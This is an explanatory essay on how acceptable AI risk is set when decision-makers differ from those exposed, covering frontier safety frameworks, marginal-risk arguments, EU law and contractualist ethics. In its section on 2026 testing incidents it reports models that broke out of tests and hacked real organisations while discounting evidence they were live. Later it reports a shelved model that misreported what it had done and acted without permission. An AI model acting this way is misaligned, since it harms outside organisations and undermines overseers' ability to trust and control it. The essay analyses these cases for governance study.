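# Acceptable risk in AI when those who set it are not those exposed to it

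## Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger that a decision-maker chooses to leave in place, usually because removing it would cost too much or sacrifice something useful. Every technology in wide use carries some. Engineers and aviation authorities set the level for aircraft, and medicines regulators set it for drugs. In artificial intelligence (AI), much of the decision rests with the companies that build general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. These companies test a new model, add safeguards, and then judge whether the remaining danger is small enough for release.

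Many of the people who live with that judgement had no part in it. Some live in other countries, some speak languages in which the company did little testing, and some never use the product. A company can expose them to more danger than they would have accepted, or be too careful and withhold a tool they would gladly have used despite its risks. Telling either error from a sound decision requires terms for describing risk and a way to track who decides, who benefits and who is exposed.

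### Risk in numbers

In technical work, risk is usually the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity, which gives the expected harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 brought this usage into risk analysis, and it is now standard in many disciplines.

Suppose a medical chatbot has a million users and, without safeguards, one in 100,000 would die each year by acting on a wrong answer. That is ten expected deaths a year. If the company's safeguards catch nine in ten of those answers, one expected death a year remains. The risk left after all safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and risk tolerance is the most residual risk a decision-maker will accept. A company with a tolerance of two deaths a year would release this chatbot, while a company with a tolerance of one death every two years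 would not.

Weighing the remaining death against the chatbot's usefulness requires a common unit, and economists generally use money. This practice grew out of a dispute over whose deaths count. In 1950 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recommended a military strategy that would have killed a great many aircrew. Its analysts had left the crews' lives out of the calculation, in effect valuing them at zero, and the Air Force objected. RAND then tried to include a value for lives but had trouble finding one. Thomas Schelling, an economist there, proposed deriving it from people's own choices. If a person would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for 400 dollars, the implied value of a life is 10,000 times 400, or 4 million dollars.

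Analysts weigh small changes in the risk of death using a sum called the value of a statistical life. If that sum is 10 million dollars, the chatbot's residual risk of one in a million per user counts as a cost of ten dollars. If the service is worth more than ten dollars a year to the average user, releasing it has a net benefit by this measure.

The result would be the same if the one expected death fell entirely on speakers of a language in which the safeguards work badly. Risk-benefit analysis often leaves out such questions of distribution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even though analysts could put numbers on them.

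### Three roles and seven questions

The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed in 2007 to add the people to the analysis. They distinguish three roles in a risk decision. The decision-maker settles whether the risk goes ahead, the beneficiary gains from it, and the exposed person may suffer the harm. One person may hold one role, two or all three. Hermansson and Hansson then put seven questions about how the roles relate:

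1. How far do the exposed people themselves benefit from the risk?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the exposed people decide about their own exposure?
5. Can they get all the relevant information about it?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include?
7. Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure?

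*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) explains the purpose of each question. An analyst can ask about fairness without knowing the probabilities. That question is partly meant to avoid putting new risks on people who already bear others. Compensation need not be money, which can look like a bribe. Information is relevant if it would change what a person does. Future generations are the standard example of people nobody can consult. The last question is about trust, because the public may stop cooperating with officials or companies that profit from endangering others.

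Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The analyst first identifies the people concerned and gives each of them one or more of the roles. The analyst then makes a finer classification, looking for ethically problematic combinations of roles. Finally, the analyst weighs risks and benefits for each individual and examines their distribution, as well as rights and power. In this last step the analyst also considers minor roles, such as those of experts and journalists. Hansson means the procedure to supplement the ordinary estimate of probabilities and severities.

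A solo climber decides, benefits and takes the risk, so outsiders have little ground for complaint. A person who is exposed but neither benefits nor decides is in the worst position. Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. Taken strictly, this right would forbid driving in any town where someone else lives, so it has to give way in many cases. One reason he gives for allowing exceptions is that people exchange risks, so A may endanger B by driving because B may do the same to A. Someone who only bears the risk gets nothing in return. People can also object to having no say, even if no harm follows. *Dominating Risk Impositions* treats this as domination, which means being subject to another's power without a check one can use.

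Decision-makers who benefit from a risk without being exposed to it have a reason to find it acceptable, which gives others a reason to doubt their judgment. For example, Indonesia has never run a commercial nuclear plant and is considering a small reactor from a Singapore-based company, of a type that nobody has yet built. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand report that policymakers and manufacturers made most of the decisions. People near the site would be exposed, and whether they would also benefit depends on where the electricity goes.

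Chatbot users often both benefit from the product and bear its risks. The trade-off may be a good one for them, but someone else chose it. A distant regulator may make decisions about a product while having nothing to gain or fear from it. That removes the temptation to approve too much, but it also means the regulator loses nothing by banning a tool that the people affected would have chosen.

### The testing incidents of 2026

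In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had entered the computer systems of real outside organisations during testing. Anthropic (2026), the American developer of the Claude models, examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported similar events at Meta and Google.

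The decision-makers were the developers' staff who designed the tests and approved them under company procedures. A larger group benefited, including the developers, who need to know what a model can do before they sell it; their customers; and anyone who is safer because testers found a dangerous ability early. The people exposed were those who ran or relied on the systems that the models entered. An analyst working only from the test plan would have identified no one as exposed, because the models were supposed to work in a closed environment. The analyst needed to start with the residual risk, which included the chance that the enclosure would fail.

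The exposed organisations benefited a little from the testing, as does anyone with computers to defend. They gained almost nothing from their own exposure, because a properly sealed test would have taught the developers as much about the models. An organisation may have learned of a weakness in its defences, but it had not asked to be tested. This distribution of risk and benefit is hard to call fair. The developers can answer that releasing models without such tests would endanger far more people. That is a good argument for testing, but it does not justify the live connection, which was a mistake.

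Compensation could partly address this. A developer could pay for the clean-up or help the organisation strengthen its systems, and the worry about bribery is weaker when payment follows a harm that nobody agreed to. Cutting the test machines off from the internet would do more, and the developer would bear the burden of that precaution.

The outside organisations had no say in the decisions and did not know about them beforehand. A warning would have been relevant information, because a company that expects an intruder can watch for one. But nobody could have sent a warning, since nobody knew which organisations the models would reach. For the same reason, nobody could ask the exposed people for their consent, just as nobody can ask future generations. Somebody else had to represent their interests, perhaps by setting a general rule for test environments or by inspecting those environments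 from outside.

The developers gained from the tests that exposed others. They also supplied much of what the public knows about the incidents. Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what their makers intended, which is evidence of its candour. But outsiders still depend largely on the developers to learn how many such incidents there were.

These answers would be the same whether or not the organisations could sue, and whether or not a regulator could halt the tests. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand make this objection to the method in general, arguing that it follows individuals in their roles and overlooks the institutions around them. Those institutions differ greatly even between countries with long nuclear experience. In France the state owns the utility that runs the reactors, while in the United States many companies run them. Douglas et al. (2025),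 who apply the three roles to AI, partly meet the objection by counting the institutions that determine how an AI system is used as part of the system.

### What experts think about vulnerability and responsibility

A few incidents cannot show how often different people hold these roles. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries a related question. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees the other members' anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. They covered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

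For each risk, the panel scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5, once for vulnerability and once for responsibility. Vulnerability covered exposure, meaning how much an actor deals with or depends on AI systems, and sensitivity, meaning how badly the actor would suffer if the harm happened. Responsibility covered how far an actor ought to lead in addressing the risk, how far it had the skills and resources to do so, and how far it helped cause the harm. "Affected stakeholders" were people, such as consumers or employees, who are subject to AI decisions without necessarily using AI themselves.

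| Actor | Typical median vulnerability | Typical median responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Affected stakeholders | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| AI users | 4–5 | 3 at most |
| General-purpose AI developers | 3–4 | 4–5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study groups as governance actors, also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. Developers of specialised AI scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability. Companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 on most risks, the lowest of all. The score for users' responsibility is less certain than it looks, because Saeri and colleagues describe that responsibility in their discussion as moderate to high for many risks.

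Developers' moderate vulnerability score reflects lawsuits, damaged reputations and action by regulators, while users and the public face the direct harm. The experts also agreed less often on moderate scores, reaching consensus on 14 per cent of the pairings of actor and risk that they scored as moderately vulnerable, compared with 81 per cent of those they scored as extremely vulnerable.

Saeri and colleagues point out that other industries have the same split. Air passengers and patients suffer most when an aircraft or a medicine fails, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing it. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and a public expectation of low risk push those responsible to protect those who are vulnerable. The study describes comparable arrangements for AI as "nascent or absent". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks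 from Artificial Intelligence*, the web page that presents the study, concludes that voluntary action by developers will not be enough.

The ratings give that conclusion some support, but they are specialists' opinions, not measurements of harm. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years, for instance more than a million deaths. Specialists often put higher odds on extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The responsibility scores are limited too, because who ought to answer for a harm is largely a moral and legal question that a poll cannot settle. It is also unclear from a single score whether the experts thought that developers should act, could act or had caused the harm. The panel did not judge which countermeasures would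 work.

"Affected stakeholders" is the broadest category and the most limiting for studying who sets risks for whom, because it includes almost everyone. Readers cannot tell from a score of 4 or 5 whether a Hausa speaker in Kano is more exposed than an English speaker in London. Also, 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America.

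## How AI developers decide which risks are acceptable

The largest AI developers explain how they judge risk in published policies called frontier safety frameworks, which cover the severe risks they test for, the safeguards they apply and who approves a release. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and all three have since rewritten theirs.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still in force in December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It overlaps with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's own rules for the most serious dangers.

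Both companies confine these policies to extreme harm. OpenAI's covers, among other things, single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over a billion dollars, and Anthropic's covers catastrophes such as threats to human existence. A medical chatbot that causes one death a year among a million users would probably fall under neither. Anthropic addresses lesser harms through its usage policy and other work.

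### One release, step by step

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, is about Astra, the first model the company placed at its highest level of cybersecurity risk. Such decisions begin long before the model exists, when the developer chooses which threats to consider.

OpenAI's staff choose which risks to list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation of opinion; and loss of control over a model. They rely on their own research and, where they think it appropriate, take comments from academics, industry bodies and governments. The only authorities they name are the US government and the European Commission. A hospital in Lagos is also exposed to cyberattacks, but its staff and patients have no part in the choice unless OpenAI consults their government.

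Staff then set a capability threshold for each threat, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the threat became serious. OpenAI's top tier for cyberattacks is a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is a model that would let a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Choosing a threshold largely sets a company's risk tolerance, because models below it need fewer safeguards. But the thresholds describe only the model and include no estimate of how many people the threat could reach or where they live.

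OpenAI's own staff do much of the testing, using automated tests whose scores are proxies for the real danger. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Staff therefore also consider evidence from outside testing organisations and from specialists who try to make the model misbehave, before making what they call a holistic judgment. They treat any single result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later get more out of it than the testers did. When they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, they have sometimes treated it as though it had. With Astra, they first announced that the model might reach the critical level, then ran more tests and concluded that it did. Outsiders can take part at this step, but the company picks them for their technical knowledge, and nobody takes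 part as a likely victim of the attack.

OpenAI has not set out risk tiers for the manipulation of opinion. It calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely largely on monitoring after release, so the public is exposed to this risk before the company has measured it.

OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards because of Astra's rating. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that block suspicious exchanges, watch accounts for abuse, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters against weapons requests. A vaccine researcher at an institute the company does not know must work with the filters on, which is a small example of too much caution.

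Staff next estimate the residual risk, which the two companies judge by different tests. OpenAI compares the risk with its own standard. Its staff consider the size and probability of the harm, allow a safety margin, and decide whether the risk is within "acceptable levels". If it is not, the company holds the model back until further safeguards reduce the risk. If it is, staff write a justification, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level, so readers who learn that a model passed still can't tell what would have made it fail.

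Such conditions can change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolating a very capable model from other computers is not enough by itself to contain it. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation and now monitors its models in most internal and external uses.

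Anthropic estimates the remaining risk from each threat and then asks whether the benefits justify it from the point of view of the world at large. In the company's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, its staff assess the danger that its own models might work against human interests. They argue that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that severe, pervasive faults nobody has noticed are very unlikely. They base this partly on experience with Anthropic's earlier models. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude itself.

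Engineers call a structured, evidence-based argument of this kind a safety case, and companies in aviation and nuclear power have long had to make them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats them as an aspiration for AI, because unexpected abilities at each new level of capability make it hard to be as rigorous. A further difficulty with Anthropic's test is that it counts exposed people as part of the world at large, but allows a large enough benefit to some people to outweigh a harm to others, and Anthropic's staff estimate both the benefit and the harm.

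Executives then approve or refuse the release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, subject to oversight by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, only after approving the risk report. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the company's own governance bodies decide after staff have made a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level. None of these decision-makers has the job of representing the people exposed to the risks.

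Most people exposed to the risk can learn of the decision only when the company publishes it. OpenAI issues a system card, a technical account of a model's tests and safeguards, at launch. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already examined. Anthropic may remove passages from the public version to protect trade secrets or public safety, though at least 200 employees see the full text. Users who object can stop using the product, an option that other exposed people lack.

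### Twelve frameworks compared

AI companies commonly set their risk tolerance without outside involvement. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from the practice of safety-critical industries. The companies earned between 8 and 35 per cent of the marks. None documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost every company scored zero on seeking outside or public input into that choice.

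SaferAI scored written commitments, so its scores don't reflect whether companies kept their promises or consulted widely without promising to. The texts it scored date from 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published new ones since. OpenAI now commits to documenting why it accepts a given residual risk, which is an improvement. But it can justify the risk of one model without explaining how it chose its tolerance. It also says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders.

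### Marginal risk and the case against pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, regardless of what other companies did. A February 2026 rewrite loosened this commitment by allowing arguments from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available systems already pose. If a rival sells an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a company that withholds its own may protect hardly anyone.

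Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe because the total risk depends on every developer. If careful developers stop while the rest carry on, it says, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Other developers have kept similar flexibility. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly and did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

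A simple calculation supports part of the argument, that one company acting alone does little to reduce the risk. Suppose that five companies sell models, that an attacker tries all of them, and that each model's safeguards fail half the time, independently of the others. With *n* models that each fail with probability *p*, the attacker succeeds with at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which here is about 97 per cent. If one company withdraws its model, or keeps selling it but cuts its failure rate to one in ten, the probability falls to about 94 per cent.

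The same example shows the problem with relying on marginal risk. Each of the five companies can truthfully say that its model adds only three percentage points to the attacker's chance of success, so all five may pass the test while the attacker still succeeds 97 times in 100. The people exposed face that total risk, but the five marginal contributions add up to only about 16 points, and no company counts the remaining 81 or so as its own. If all five cut their failure rate to one in ten, the attacker would succeed 41 times in 100.

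Marginal comparisons with rivals' current products also have a baseline that moves as new models are released. If every new model raises the existing risk by a tenth, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. Developers avoid this in some capability thresholds by comparing a model with the tools available in a fixed year. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for help with known biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic gives the AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for help with novel ones.

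Anthropic places some limits on its own use of the marginal risk argument. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. If the company relies partly on the argument while the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation. It also promises to delay its most capable models as needed if it clearly leads the field and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker.

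The argument for continuing development assumes that rivals would carry on regardless, but rivals react to one another. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's effort to stay at the front induces other companies to race. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks it also lets Anthropic pull other companies towards better safety practices. For example, he describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic, after which those firms usually took more interest in it. The argument depends largely on which effect is stronger, but neither writer offers a measurement, and the company making the estimate earns money from continuing.

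*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about such constraints is better than making promises a company would not keep. It also warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### How developers answer the criticism

Outside scrutiny of developers is growing, but Anthropic's external reviewers can only criticise its decisions, not stop them. Anthropic says it will usually seek comments on its risk reports from trusted outsiders. It requires a full external review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review. The reviewing organisation must have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company asks it to publish its comments within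 30 days.

In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations that study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive. Even with full access, such assessors mainly check whether a developer has its facts right. That protects exposed people from the developer's mistakes, but it does not show how much risk those people would accept.

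The companies also say that they should not be making these decisions alone. Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards. A common rule would directly address the weakness of marginal risk. In the example of the five companies, it could lower the attacker's chances from 97 to 41 per cent. Whether the people exposed to the risk had a say would still depend on whom the third parties consulted.

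Developers have also held back models they had planned to release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI gave up a more capable product, which is good evidence that its internal standards can override a launch plan. But the company both set the bar and decided whether the model had met it. Faults like these would also have troubled its own customers, so the case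 is weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats a risk that falls mainly on people who are not its customers.

Two months later Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision shows that a developer can slow down on its own for a short time. Investors did not seem to mind. The company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what would happen if a careful company stopped for a year. Amodei still considers a halt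 to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### What European law leaves to the provider

European law gives a regulator some power over these decisions but leaves much of the judgement to the provider, the company that puts an AI system or model on the market. Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must identify hazards and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges, but in practice the provider does, because it runs the process. The article also sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, although regulators in some other industries do set such limits.

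Article 9 does place some demands on that judgement. The provider must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds it has set beforehand. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it need not ask those groups what they think. A non-binding explanatory passage in the Act recommends involving experts and outside stakeholders when relevant.

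Different provisions cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, including measurable tiers and a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. It must also say whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision, but it may answer that they don't.

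The developer submits its framework and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can demand further information, impose fines or restrict a model. The Commission can therefore challenge a company's judgment that a risk is acceptable. This mainly protects people in the EU, because the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. Under OpenAI's framework, the directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes and an American company in the group is responsible for compliance with California's law, but OpenAI assigns nobody a similar duty towards people elsewhere.

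## Weighing benefits to some against risks to others

OpenAI's "acceptable levels", Anthropic's appeal to the world at large and the criteria that providers write under European law all leave open the moral question of when someone may put one person at risk to benefit another. Economists and philosophers have proposed several tests, which give different answers even in a simple case.

Suppose a company sells a product that is worth 50 dollars more than its price to each of a million users, for a total benefit of 50 million dollars. The product also exposes 200,000 people who do not use it to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each, so the expected number of deaths is two. At 10 million dollars a life, the expected harm is 20 million dollars, or 100 dollars for each exposed person.

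Real products seldom divide people so neatly into users and people exposed to the risks. But Endörfer (2025) writes in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that many real activities produce one group that expects to gain overall and another that expects to lose, and he thinks the need for a justification is clearest in those cases.

### Cost-benefit analysis

The product passes a cost-benefit test by 30 million dollars. The standard defence of such tests, given by the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939, is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here, if each user gave up 20 dollars of their 50-dollar benefit, every exposed person could receive 100 dollars and each user would still gain 30. But the test requires only that this payment be possible, so the product passes even if the users keep the full 50 dollars and the exposed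 people bear the risk without compensation.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this method lets a large enough advantage to others justify any disadvantage to one person. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic value to the country exceeds the harm to health. The neighbours bear all of that harm and receive only a small share of the money. The method also counts benefits of any size, however small. If 300 million users gained ten cents each, the total of 30 million dollars would still outweigh two expected deaths.

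The best reply is that gains and losses even out over many decisions. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, to use Hansson's figures, about 100 more people will survive each year, and almost anyone could be among them. A society that applies cost-benefit analysis to thousands of decisions will probably leave most of its members better off than one in which anyone who would lose from a project can block it.

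This reply assumes that everyone gains from some decisions and loses from others. Someone whose country or language puts them outside the market for most new products may be exposed to the risks repeatedly without receiving the benefits. The reply also fails for the largest disasters. Hansson points out that no number of other decisions could balance a nuclear war, and the same is true of the worst catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

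### Comparing people's prospects

Contractualists refuse to add up benefits across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* sets out the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh a large one. A person also cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else more. On this view, it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

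The comparison is harder when nobody knows who will suffer. Contractualists must then decide whether to compare people's prospects beforehand or what eventually happens to them. The philosopher Johann Frick compares prospects. Under his theory, ex ante contractualism, a person's complaint about a risk is their complaint about the harm itself, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. Rüger (2018) explains and criticises the theory in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

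The product fails this test. Each exposed person has a complaint worth 100 dollars against its release, while each user has a complaint worth only 50 dollars against a ban. Even a billion users would make no difference, because no single user would lose more than 50 dollars. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) defends ex ante contractualism against the worry that it is cost-benefit analysis under another name. In this case at least, ex ante contractualism and cost-benefit analysis give opposite answers.

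This protection is weaker than it looks, because the product would pass if it were worth 101 dollars to each user, even though the exposed people would still gain nothing and two of them would still be expected to die. Ex ante contractualists defend air travel in the same way. Aircraft occasionally drop debris on people who never fly, but they argue that a tiny chance of injury is a smaller burden than having to give up flying.

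The number of exposed people makes no difference either. If a product gives one user 150 dollars and exposes each of 200,000 other people to the same 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the user has the strongest complaint, so the product passes even though two deaths are expected.

Frick recognises a problem of this sort in a case about miners. Jones is trapped underground and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead cut 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent each, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones because Jones faces certain death and so has the strongest complaint. If there were 1,000 other miners, the same risk reduction would save twenty lives on average, and Frick admits that his theory "goes too far" in this case. He would supplement it with a separate principle about great loss of life.

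Rüger replies that a theory is of little use if its defenders bring in another principle whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more favourable, concluding that ex ante contractualism may not provide a whole ethics of risk but does identify considerations that any such ethics needs. The examples here support John. Comparing individual complaints explains why it is wrong to sacrifice two lives to give 300 million people ten cents each, but the product with one user shows that the number of people affected must sometimes matter too.

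### When everyone expects to gain

Suppose the original product also benefits each exposed person by 150 dollars, perhaps by making local services cheaper. After subtracting 100 dollars for the risk, each is 50 dollars ahead, the same as each user. Nobody has a complaint beforehand against releasing the product, and all 1.2 million people would have one against banning it. The product therefore passes the ex ante test, though the expected number of deaths is still two.

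Frick's main argument for accepting this result concerns a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. Rüger scores the outcomes for one child, Ann, at 0 for death, 8 for life with a paralysed leg and 10 for full health. The riskier vaccine then has an expected score of 9.99, compared with 8 for the safer one. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the riskier vaccine, and the same reasoning holds for every other child. The decision-maker could honestly tell the parents of a child who died that the choice had been in that child's best interest, given what anyone knew at the time.

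Rüger answers with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is weak, and a shot at it would kill the hostage inside. The other 25 are strong enough to stop a bullet, but flying glass would permanently disfigure the people in them. You must choose between one shot at the weak box and a shot at each of the others. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, under contractualism you should spare her, since her death is far worse than any one person's disfigurement.

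But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which one. If life with the disfigurement scores 9.5, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 with a shot at the weak box and 9.52 with shots at the rest. Under the ex ante test, you should now let the person in the weak box die. Rüger thinks that hiding the hostages' identities should not matter. He also argues that the test is again adding up small harms, because the answer depends on the number of hostages. With fewer than 21, the answer would be reversed.

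Ex ante contractualists can reply that every hostage would ask for the shot at the weak box, as Rüger accepts. Refusing would protect the victim from a gamble the victim wanted to take. The reply is strong when everyone expects to gain, as with the product that benefits exposed people by 150 dollars. It doesn't justify a product that gives them no benefit, because they would never ask for it.

Endörfer raises a different objection, about what victims are owed afterwards. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. He was one of ten million people who each faced a one in a million risk. If $500,000 would make up for the injury, a promise to pay that sum to anyone hit is worth 50 cents beforehand to each person at risk. If only prospects matter, the airlines could just as well give everyone 50 cents at the start and give Jeb nothing more, which Endörfer calls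 callous.

One answer is that people have a general duty to help the injured. Endörfer replies that if this duty covers only a trip to hospital, Jeb is still abandoned. If the duty entitles him to help worth 500,000 dollars, then even contractualists who judge by outcomes can permit air travel, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage over theirs.

A better answer is that most people would rather be insured against a terrible loss than have a little cash. Endörfer responds that they would prefer the cash if the advance payment were larger, such as 10,000 dollars. Paying that to ten million people would cost 100 billion dollars, while fully compensating the ten expected victims would cost 5 million, so those paying would have good reason to prefer compensation afterwards. But a much smaller advance payment might be enough, so the objection still holds against the theory.

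### Comparing what happens to people

Ex post contractualism, the approach Scanlon took in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), compares the outcomes people would face and does not discount a harm because its victim cannot yet be identified. The chance that the product kills at least one of the 200,000 people exposed to it is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. That person would lose their life, which compensation cannot restore, while a ban would cost nobody more than 150 dollars. So the product fails this test even if it benefits the exposed people.

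Scanlon later changed his position, arguing in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013) that the risk of harm should sometimes count on an ex ante basis. Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) argues for looking beyond prospects. In its example, two children will go blind unless a stranger gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, which scores 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second would leave one child with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, which scores 0.65. Each child has an equal chance of either result. The second medicine is riskier but gives each child a better prospect, an expected score of 0.825 rather than 0.8.

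Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which child would do worse, she would rightly choose the equal result, because helping the worse-off child matters more than a slightly higher total. She would choose it whether that child was Adam or Bill. They argue that since she already knows what she would decide with full information, she should decide that way now. Someone who thought the higher total mattered more would reject their assumption and therefore their argument.

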